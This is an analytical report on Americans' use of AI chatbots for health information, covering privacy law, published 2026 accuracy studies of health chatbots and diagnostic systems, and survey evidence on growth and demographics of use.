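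One explanation is that the benefit is immediate, while a data leak may never happen. A person looking at an abnormal liver test on a Friday evening can have it explained within seconds. Some people may also reduce the risk by removing their name first or typing in a single number. KFF's published results don't distinguish between sharing a cholesterol reading and sharing a complete medical file.

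Pew Research Center asked people who use chatbots for health information how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Of these users, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too comfortable or not comfortable at all. The question was partly hypothetical, because people could answer it whether or not they had shared anything. The large share who would be somewhat comfortable may explain how people in KFF's survey could upload their information and still worry about it.

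Gallup asked all its respondents how comfortable they were sharing health issues with AI tools. One question covered physical health issues, including symptoms, diagnoses, test results and medications. The other, West Health-Gallup's *Comfort sharing mental health issues with AI tools*, covered issues such as loneliness, depression, anxiety and anger. Both offered four answers from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable", plus "not applicable". Neither the release nor Gallup's report includes the results. The results would show whether people are less comfortable sharing mental health issues than physical ones, which Pew's single question can't show.

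The comfort questions may also be the basis for a claim in the subtitle of West Health's release, that most recent AI users "still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations". The release doesn't repeat the claim or give any figure that supports it. If the claim is based on those questions, it overstates the results, because someone uncomfortable telling a chatbot about depression may be just as uncomfortable telling a doctor.

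The closest result in the release suggests the opposite, since 18% of recent users turned to AI partly because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Pew found that 18% of all adults, or about 53% of chatbot health users, used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

West Health's claim could still be true. Verasight found in May 2026 that more than eight in ten adults had never disclosed mental health concerns to an AI tool. But many of them may have had no such concerns, or may not have told a doctor either. Asking a chatbot about an embarrassing symptom first might also make it easier to raise with a doctor.

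### When HIPAA covers a chatbot

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) keeps medical records private only when certain organizations hold them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Mobile Health Apps Interactive Tool*, a guide for app developers, lists the law's "covered entities" as health plans, clearinghouses and most healthcare providers. HIPAA also applies to their "business associates", the companies that handle health information on their behalf.

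HIPAA can therefore cover some uses of the same chatbot technology but not others. If a hospital gives patients a chatbot that handles their records on its behalf, the company behind the chatbot is a business associate and HIPAA applies. Healthcare organizations that buy business versions of AI tools from OpenAI or Anthropic can negotiate an agreement that commits the company to protecting patient data (MedCity News, 2026). The federal health department can investigate and penalize HIPAA violations.

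A person who pastes a blood test into a consumer chatbot on their own has no such protection, because they are not a covered entity and the company isn't working for one. If the test came from a hospital, the hospital still has to protect its own copy, but HIPAA doesn't cover the copy in the chat.

The same is true when a patient has the hospital send the records directly. According to guidance from HHS, the federal health department, HIPAA stops protecting the information once an app the law doesn't cover receives it at the patient's request. If someone later breaks into the app, the hospital is not liable under HIPAA. The hospital also generally can't refuse to send the records because it doubts the app's security, even if the app stores data without encryption. The guidance doesn't mention chatbots, but its definition of "app" includes any software that receives the records.

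This has become more important since KFF's poll. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect supported medical records and Apple Health to the chatbot. Users can now share years of records at once instead of pasting in a single result. OpenAI describes the connection as secure, but good security does not make a company subject to HIPAA.

The FTC can still act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as sharing health information after telling users it would stay private. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires most health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach, which includes the company sharing their identifiable health information without permission. It is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a health app when someone asks it a health question.

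Users depend heavily on each company's promises. KFF notes that companies commonly train chatbots on users' conversations, though some have said they won't use conversations from their health products. Such a promise may not cover the company's ordinary chatbot, where many people also ask about their health.

Some of the information users share is also about other people, who never agreed to share it. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot whether her mother's breast cancer raises her own risk discloses her mother's diagnosis. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* raises the question of how companies should treat health information that their systems infer about non-users.

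## How good the advice is: tests published in 2026

Gallup asked people what they thought of AI's health advice but did not check whether it was right. Several research teams did check such advice, and the results they reported in 2026 varied widely. In one trial, people did no better with a chatbot than without one, while in other tests AI was far more accurate than doctors. Much of the difference comes from who supplied the information. A model can be very accurate when it receives a complete description of a case, but a person at home has to decide what to type, make sense of the reply and choose what to do, and can go wrong at each step.

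### A trial with members of the public

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online platform, paid them £2.25 each and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they thought might be responsible and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

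Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, which could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers, and each participant gave at most two.

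When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

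On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with web searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming a condition, but chatbot users did about as well as everyone else at deciding where to go for care. That decision usually matters more for safety, because a person who goes to an emergency room with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor there.

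### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much went wrong before the user gave a final answer.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
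| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Only about a third of users' final answers included a relevant condition, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned one.

Part of the trouble was that users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only partial information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Patients leave things out with doctors too, because they don't know which symptoms matter, but doctors learn to ask for what is missing.

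Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One reply correctly advised emergency care, while the other advised lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users narrowed the discussion themselves by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause.

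The usual tests of medical chatbots would have missed much of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient instead of a person. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

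Doctors can also fail to get the full benefit of a good model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The main objection to the trial is its age. The researchers collected the answers between August and October 2024, using models released that year. Much stronger models were available when Gallup began its survey a year later. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better. More questions from the model could recover some of the missing details. The larger problem was that people didn't act on correct suggestions, and more questions would help less with that unless the model also presented its conclusions more clearly.

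Another objection is that nobody in the trial was ill. A person with a real headache can answer questions that the written scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, which could make the conversation harder. The ten scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search often works well, so chatbots might have a greater advantage with rare ones.

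### ChatGPT Health and its first independent test

By the time the trial appeared in print, technology companies were offering chatbots specifically for health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, according to NDTV (2026). The service was free and separate from the ordinary chatbot, but users had to sign up for it, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. Medical Economics describes it as a tool that lets patients sync their medical records and ask about their care.

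Microsoft has a similar product, Copilot Health. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says the company expects to improve the product with a healthcare model it is creating with the Mayo Clinic.

None of Gallup's respondents could have used ChatGPT Health, because the last questionnaires were returned on December 22, 2025, before the tool was released. The number of early users is uncertain. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that about 40 million people a day were using the tool within weeks of its release. That figure probably covers everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, since Axios reported the same figure for ChatGPT in January and OpenAI did not begin the general US launch of ChatGPT Health until July.

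Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, tested how well ChatGPT Health handled triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care. They ran the test between January 9 and 11, two to four days after the service launched. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. According to the researchers' log, it was running on gpt-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

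The team wrote 30 medical situations in two versions each, one with measurements such as blood tests and vital signs and one without. They entered each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 answers. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room immediately. Three doctors had already used medical guidelines to decide which choice was right. In half the cases, they accepted either of two neighboring choices.

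The 52% comes from 64 answers about just two situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood). The researchers separately tested four emergencies with more obvious symptoms, and ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency room every time.

| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
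| Stroke | 32 | 0 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 32 | 0 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 32 | 0 |
| Tear in the aorta | 32 | 0 |

The 52% therefore mostly reflects answers about one asthma attack. Across all six emergencies, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers (17%). Neither percentage shows how often it would miss an emergency among its actual users, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The 16 versions of a case also differ in only a few details, so 32 answers about the same asthma attack are much less informative than answers about 32 different patients would be.

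The asthma case is still worrying because ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, even though the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The version with measurements also included signs of approaching respiratory failure. Some replies mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetes case, one reply correctly identified early ketoacidosis but wrongly advised waiting for a doctor's appointment.

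Errors in the other direction were common too. Of the answers about problems that patients could safely monitor at home, 65% recommended seeing a doctor. That included 61 of the 64 answers given without measurements and 22 of the 64 given with them. ChatGPT Health sent a young adult with rectal bleeding to a doctor in 31 of 32 answers, although the researchers considered home monitoring sufficient. Such advice could lead to millions of unnecessary appointments if many people followed it, though some doctors might call it sensible caution.

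ChatGPT Health did better on problems of intermediate urgency. It gave the right advice in 93% of answers about patients who should see a doctor within weeks, and in 77% when patients should see one within a day or two. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard biomedical informatics researcher who did not take part in the study, said chatbots were "least safe at the clinical extremes".

The test's clearest weakness is that it did not allow a conversation. The researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter even if it would normally ask a question. In real use, it might have asked the asthma patient how quickly the breathing was getting worse. A user would also read the whole explanation, which sometimes included advice on when to seek emergency care sooner. But the researchers supplied clear and complete descriptions, including laboratory results that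 a person having an asthma attack at home would not have. The Oxford trial suggests that real users would leave out some of the information the model needed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined whether irrelevant details changed the advice. In cases with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted 13% of the time when the message included a statement meant to sway it, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and 3% of the time when it did not. They found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but the test was too small to rule one out.

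ChatGPT Health was supposed to display an alert with a crisis line number when a user was at high risk of suicide. In one scenario involving a specific suicide plan, the alert appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only the person's thoughts and symptoms, but in none when it also included medically reassuring laboratory results and vital signs.

The full counts suggest the alerts were erratic. They appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) about people with a specific method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) about the others, and never appeared in four of the seven scenarios. That is a serious failure. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, said in Mount Sinai's release that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the difference between 17% and 20% is too small to show that higher-risk people were less likely to see one.

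OpenAI can change the system at any time, and Mount Sinai cautions that the study describes its performance at a single point in time. The team plans to test later versions.

### Questions that invite misinformation

Most people who ask AI about health have non-emergency questions, such as whether a supplement works or what a diagnosis means. A different set of studies covers these.

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues tested five chatbots in February 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. They asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five topics and published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or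 to harm.

The researchers wrote their questions to resemble common health queries and popular misinformation, and to push the chatbots toward bad advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it cannot show how often ordinary questions get bad answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have overstated the problem.

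Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The other nine came from closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. A person who asks which alternative treatments help with cancer is therefore more likely to get bad advice than one who asks whether a particular treatment works.

Chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. That result matters for Gallup's respondents because nutrition and exercise was their most common topic. But a request for a high-protein dinner is easier to answer than a question that repeats a popular myth about diet.

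The chatbots rarely expressed doubt. They declined to answer only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. Their reference lists were on average only 40% complete, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list. A user who tries to check an answer may find that the cited article doesn't exist.

BMJ Group also reports that Grok gave 29 highly problematic answers out of 50, but this figure probably includes all its problematic answers. If all 29 were highly problematic, Grok would account for most of the 49 highly problematic answers from the five chatbots, which would be hard to reconcile with the finding that their overall quality did not differ significantly.

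Two narrower studies used models closer to those available to Gallup's respondents. *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes* describes a test of six models, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 multiple-choice questions about diabetes in pregnancy. All six were fairly accurate, and ChatGPT-5 did best. The models' explanations were generally harder to read than guidelines recommend for patient material.

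Newer models also continued to produce fabricated references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references on rosacea, a common skin condition, were fabricated, depending on the measurement. DeepSeek's share ranged from 10% to 58%. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

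The rosacea study also cites a test by Draelos and colleagues that used questions from patients seeking medical advice. They judged 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot, with GPT-4o at 13%. If each answer had a 5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, about 40% of people who asked ten questions would get at least one unsafe answer. That is well above the 11% of recent users in Gallup's survey who thought they had ever received unsafe advice, though the models and questions differed.

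### A system that outperformed doctors

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study with a very different result. The company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

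MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) uses AI to simulate a panel of doctors working on a case together. The panel begins with little information, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as results come in. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that many other medical AI systems receive all the symptoms and test results at once. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid that this is unrealistic because "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary".

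Working step by step addresses a known weakness of language models, because a system that must keep asking for evidence has more chances to correct a bad first guess. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes another group of researchers, who concluded that doctors keep several possible diagnoses open and gradually narrow them down, while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers".

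It also has to choose its tests carefully, because the benchmark assigns each one a cost. A version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft designed to save money still diagnosed 81% of the complex cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Lapid also reports that its diagnoses cost less than the physicians' did. These costs are estimates from a simulation, so a hospital might not save as much.

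The physicians scored low, but they worked alone on some of the most confusing cases in medicine, for which a general doctor would normally consult specialists. Microsoft did not compare its system with teams of specialists. Still, the large lead on emergency department cases suggests that the result does not depend only on rare diseases. Another study in *Science*, summarized in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that OpenAI's o1 model consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases.

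These studies show that AI can diagnose patients better than individual doctors when it gets the information it needs. People typing symptoms at home rarely provide that information. In Microsoft's test, a program called the Gatekeeper used the case record to answer questions from the AI system, MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that the Gatekeeper could also generate plausible results for tests the original doctors had not performed. MAI-DxO could order a scan and read the result immediately, while someone at home may have only a thermometer and perhaps a blood pressure cuff.

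The Gatekeeper also never left out a symptom from embarrassment or misunderstood a question. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients had a similar advantage and did almost twice as well as real people using the same chatbots.

Microsoft scored the final diagnosis, but someone with stomach pain at midnight mainly needs to know whether to go to a hospital now. ChatGPT Health's handling of the diabetes case shows that a model can diagnose correctly and still give the wrong advice about whether to go. The people in Microsoft's emergency department cases had already decided to seek care. Far more of the people who consult a chatbot at home have nothing seriously wrong with them, so a test made up of hospital cases cannot show how often the system would alarm them needlessly.

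Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that would fill part of this gap. Patients in emergency department waiting rooms will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Which results apply to Gallup's respondents

Gallup's recent users consulted AI between late September and December 2025, and none of these tests reproduces how they used it. The MAI-DxO results are the weakest evidence about the advice they received, because MAI-DxO was a research system with far more information than they could have provided. The results are better evidence of what future health chatbots might do if they can obtain test results and question patients well.

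The ChatGPT Health test was the closest in time to the survey, beginning 18 days after it ended. The test used a GPT-5 model, and some respondents who asked ChatGPT about symptoms that autumn probably used a related one. The test results suggest that these respondents would have received good advice about an obvious stroke but less reliable advice about an illness gradually becoming dangerous.

The Oxford models were about a year older than the ones respondents used, so the models' own errors had probably become less common. The users' difficulties likely lasted longer, because a new model does not make people better at knowing which symptoms to mention, although a better model could prompt them for this information.

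More than half of recent users had used AI within a web search, but none of these studies separately tested the summaries that appear above search results. The AI cannot ask the user a follow-up question before it shows a summary, and the search may be only two or three words long. The accuracy of a full conversation with ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of these summaries.

The randomized studies by Tan and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues involved health app users and real patients, but neither tested whether people who had not yet decided to see a doctor correctly judged how urgently they needed one.

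The Oxford finding on levels of care is the most relevant result for the visits that people skipped because of AI. Chatbot users chose the right level about as often as people who used other sources, mainly web searches and their own knowledge, so the trial gives no sign that the chatbots of 2024 led to worse decisions than an ordinary search would have. But the people in Gallup's survey who skipped a visit said they would otherwise have seen a provider. The right comparison for them is between a chatbot's advice and a professional's examination, and the Oxford trial had no group that saw a doctor.

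## What surveys taken during 2026 show about growth and who uses AI

The number of Americans who regularly ask AI about their health grew between 2024 and 2026. The best evidence is a question that KFF asked in June 2024 and again in May 2026. The share of adults using AI for health information and advice at least once a month rose from 17% to 29%, or from roughly 45 million people to 77 million.

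Polls from the first seven months of 2026 gave figures for AI and health ranging from 8% to 59%. As in 2025, the figures differ mostly because the polls asked different questions, so only a poll that repeats its own question can show growth.

### KFF's monthly question

KFF asked 2,428 adults in 2024 and 2,480 adults between May 7 and 31, 2026, how often, if at all, they used AI to find health information and advice.

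| How often | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

Each poll has a margin of error of ±3 percentage points, so the margin on the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The 12-point increase in monthly use is nearly three times that. The true increase was probably between 8 and 16 points.

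Daily use did not measurably change. The growth came from people who ask AI about their health weekly or monthly, and from an even larger number who ask only occasionally. This makes sense, since few people have a new health question every day.

KFF's figure of 6% for daily use of AI for health in 2024 is probably too high. AP-NORC (2026), a study by the polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC, found that 6% of adults used AI chatbots every day that year for any purpose, and probably not all of them asked about health every day. Some of KFF's respondents may have exaggerated or answered carelessly. If about as many did so in both years, they would raise both totals without affecting the increase.

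The comparison also depends on KFF having worded the question the same way in both years. The 2026 question was about "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or chatbots", with ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude as examples. KFF says it footnotes any changes in wording, and it prints both years' results under the 2026 wording without a footnote. However, Presiado and colleagues mentioned only "AI chatbots" when they reported the 2024 results. If KFF did add the word "tools", some people may have said yes in 2026 because of AI summaries in web search. But this would explain the whole increase only if the older wording would have missed about two fifths of the monthly users in 2026, which is unlikely because all three examples are chatbots.

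KFF recruited both samples in the same way and interviewed people online and by phone each time. But in 2026 it invited some of the people it reached through prepaid cellphone numbers to answer online, an option KFF does not mention in its description of the 2024 poll. If everyone in that group answered by phone in 2024, the share of interviews done by phone fell from 26% to 15%. Even if people answering online were 20 percentage points more likely to report monthly use, the shift to online interviews would account for only about two points of the increase.

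KFF's data checks were stricter in 2026, removing 39 respondents compared with five in 2024. KFF also began weighting by how people voted in 2024. Neither change is likely to explain much of a 12-point increase.

If monthly use grew at a steady rate between the two polls, it would have been about 26% in late November 2025, the middle of Gallup's fieldwork. That is close to Gallup's 25%, which the Associated Press read as use in the past 30 days, but the match does not confirm that reading. Many people who told KFF they used AI "occasionally" would also have used it in any given month, so the share who used it in one particular month could have been well above 26%, and the comparison does not rule out 40%.

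### Other surveys that repeated a question

NORC also repeated its survey after a year and describes a "jump" in the use of AI for health information, with the biggest increases among adults 45 and older and first-time users. The figure in its first survey, in October 2025, was 27%, with a margin of error of ±4.1 points. If the second survey was about the same size, its figure would have to be about 33% or higher, an increase of nearly six points, for the difference to exceed the combined margin of error. NORC's description alone does not establish that the increase was that large.

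A change within one age group has to be larger to be clearly more than chance. If adults 45 and older made up half of each sample, their use would have to rise by about eight points. An increase in that group is plausible, because Burke-Garcia found in the 2025 survey that nearly three in ten adults 45 and older had not used AI for health but might in the future. The finding about first-time users is less surprising, because the share of people who have ever used something grows mainly when people try it for the first time.

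Some other evidence suggests that older people are using AI more for health. An online survey by AARP, an organization for older Americans, found that 41% of AI users over 50 had asked an AI tool a health question, and 62% of AI users said they were likely to ask one in the next 12 months. In the University of Michigan's February 2025 poll, only about a quarter of AI users aged 50 and older had used it for health information. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the gap could reflect their methods as well as growth.

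Rock Health, which invests in and advises digital health companies, also found rapid growth in its yearly survey. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 32% of about 8,000 adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in December 2025, double the share a year earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* gives the increase as 16%, but this must mean 16 percentage points, from 16% to 32%.

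The samples are too large for chance to explain a doubling. Rock Health matched its sample to the census but may not have recruited it at random. But if it recruited people the same way and asked the same question both years, much of any resulting error would cancel out in the comparison. The survey took place while Gallup's was under way, so it provides evidence about growth up to the end of 2025 but not about 2026.

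Part of the growth in health use reflects the growth of chatbots. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 33% of adults had ever used an AI chatbot in August 2024, and 49% used one in February 2026. The question changed from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", which probably makes the increase look smaller than it was, because someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes only to the older version. Chatbot use grew by about half over those 18 months, while monthly use for health in KFF's surveys grew by about 70% over 23 months. Health use may therefore have grown at about the same rate as chatbot use in general, without AI users becoming much more inclined to ask health questions.

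Pew asked the newer question again in June 2026 and got 51%. The two-point increase since February is within the margin of error, so there is no clear evidence that the number of chatbot users grew that spring.

### Polls that asked other questions

The other results from 2026 each measure use at a single point, and even those from the same organization can't be compared to show growth.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the earliest of the 2026 surveys, taken in February. The table lists it with the other polls.

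| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | Ever use chatbots to get medical advice | 20% |
| KFF | February 24–March 2 | 1,343 adults | Sought physical or mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 7–31 | 2,480 adults | How often they use AI for health information and advice | 29% at least monthly, 59% at least occasionally |
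| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults | Ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| YouGov | July 15–17 | 2,494 adults | Where they first turned for health information in the past three months | 8% turned to AI |

KFF's first poll of 2026 found that 29% of adults had used AI for physical health and 16% for mental health. Since 32% had used it for at least one of the two, about 13% had used it for both and only about 3% for mental health alone. Among all adults, 11% had asked AI for advice or coping skills for a mental health problem, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they would with a companion.

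AI was still a much less common source of health information in that poll than doctors or search engines. In the past year, 80% of adults had sought information from a professional and 68% from a search engine.

KFF's two 2026 polls are hard to reconcile. In the first, 32% of adults had used AI for health in the past year. In the second, about ten weeks later, 29% said they did so every month and another 31% occasionally. If both polls were right, nearly everyone who used AI for health in the past year did so monthly, and more than a quarter of adults used it "occasionally" but not in the past year.

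Growth over ten weeks can't explain the difference between the two polls. The first poll drew mainly on a standing panel, while the second recruited new respondents. The first also asked whether people had used AI in a fixed period, while the second let them choose a point on a scale, which may pick up more light use, as in the October 2025 polls. For the same reason, the 32% can't be compared with KFF's 17% from 2024, even though the two figures seem to show a similar increase.

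YouGov's 8% is so much lower because it counts only people who turned to AI first. Someone who called a doctor and then asked ChatGPT what the doctor meant would count under healthcare professionals, the first choice of 22%. Another 24% went first to search engines, and some of them would have read an AI summary at the top of the results. Health websites were the first choice of 12%, and friends or family were the first choice of another 12%.

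YouGov surveyed members of its online panel and weighted the results to match the adult population. It reports that 18% used AI to understand symptoms, and describes this as a share of people who had used AI for health in the past three months. The figure makes more sense as a share of all adults, because in Pew's June survey about three quarters of people who used chatbots for health had asked what was causing symptoms.

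### What asking about specific uses does to the total

Pew's two surveys in 2026 show how much the measured share of adults using chatbots for health depends on the question. In February, 20% of adults used chatbots "to get medical advice". In June, 34% used them for at least one of eight health reasons. Both samples came from the same panel, and the share of adults who used chatbots at all rose by only two points between the surveys.

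The June total was 1.7 times the February figure. In Gallup's survey, the list of topics implies a figure of roughly 40% of adults, which is 1.6 times the 25% in the headline. The similar ratios support the idea that Gallup's two figures came from a general question and a list of specific uses.

Most of the gap between Pew's surveys appears to come from the wording rather than from the use of a list. The most common of the eight reasons, getting health information quickly, was chosen by 28%, eight points above the result for February's question about medical advice. Many people who ask a chatbot about a vitamin would probably call the answer information but not medical advice. The other seven reasons together added six points, from people who had not chosen the first.

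Pew's October 2025 survey complicates this. Pasquini and colleagues asked only one question about chatbots as a source of health information, yet about 40% of adults said they got health information from chatbots at least rarely. Asking people about a list of eight reasons should have identified more users than that single question did, especially eight months later.

The likely explanation is that the June survey gave its list only to the 51% who had first said they used chatbots, while the October survey asked everyone and offered "rarely" as an answer. A man whose daughter looks up his symptoms on ChatGPT might say he rarely gets health information from a chatbot, but he would say no when asked if he uses one. KFF also asked everyone how often they used AI for health, and 59% said at least occasionally, more than the share Pew found using chatbots for any purpose.

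A list of uses or a frequency scale can therefore raise the total, and a screening question can lower it. Gallup's topics page gives percentages of all respondents, so the implied total of about 40% is well within the range other pollsters found.

The 2026 polls also give reason to doubt that weighting could reduce Gallup's large group of recent users to 25% of adults. Weighting lowered the share of chatbot health users by only three points in Pew's June survey, from 37% (1,306 of 3,488 respondents) to 34%. In KFF's first poll, it lowered the share of users by two points, from 34% (458 of 1,343) to 32%. Gallup's 2,407 recent users were 42.5% of its sample, so weighting would have to lower their share by more than 17 points to reach 25%.

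### Age, education and race

Pew Research Center's June survey gives the most detailed profile of people who use chatbots for health.

| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 44% |
| Ages 30–49 | 40% |
| Ages 50–64 | 32% |
| Ages 65 and older | 17% |
| Four-year college degree or more | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
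| Lower income | 28% |
| Asian | 56% |
| Hispanic | 39% |
| Black | 35% |
| White | 29% |

Use falls with age, mostly after 50. There are many more adults aged 30 to 49 than under 30, so the 30-to-49 group also includes far more users. Applying Pew's percentages to the age distribution in KFF's May sample suggests that about 42% of people who use chatbots for health are 30 to 49, 25% are under 30, and a third are 50 or older.

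Other surveys also found that people in their thirties and forties use AI for health about as much as the youngest adults. In Rock Health's survey, 48% of Millennials and 45% of Gen Z adults had used chatbots for health information. YouGov found that 11% of Millennials and 8% of Gen Z turned to AI first. KFF found that adults under 30 relied more on social media than on AI for health, while those aged 30 to 49 were more likely to turn to AI.

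The differences by race are harder to interpret. Pew's figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers, who may use chatbots more than Asian adults who speak little English. White adults are also older on average than Hispanic adults, and Pew's table does not adjust for age or education. The 10-point gap between those two groups would probably be smaller among people of the same age.

KFF found no difference by race or insurance coverage in the use of AI for physical health, but its survey had only 1,343 respondents and could easily have missed a small one. Use for mental health did differ by race, with 21% of Black adults, 19% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults having used AI for it in the past year. The gap by insurance was larger, at 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults. KFF points out that these characteristics overlap, since younger adults and Hispanic adults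 are more likely to be uninsured.

### Why the well-off use AI more but cite cost less

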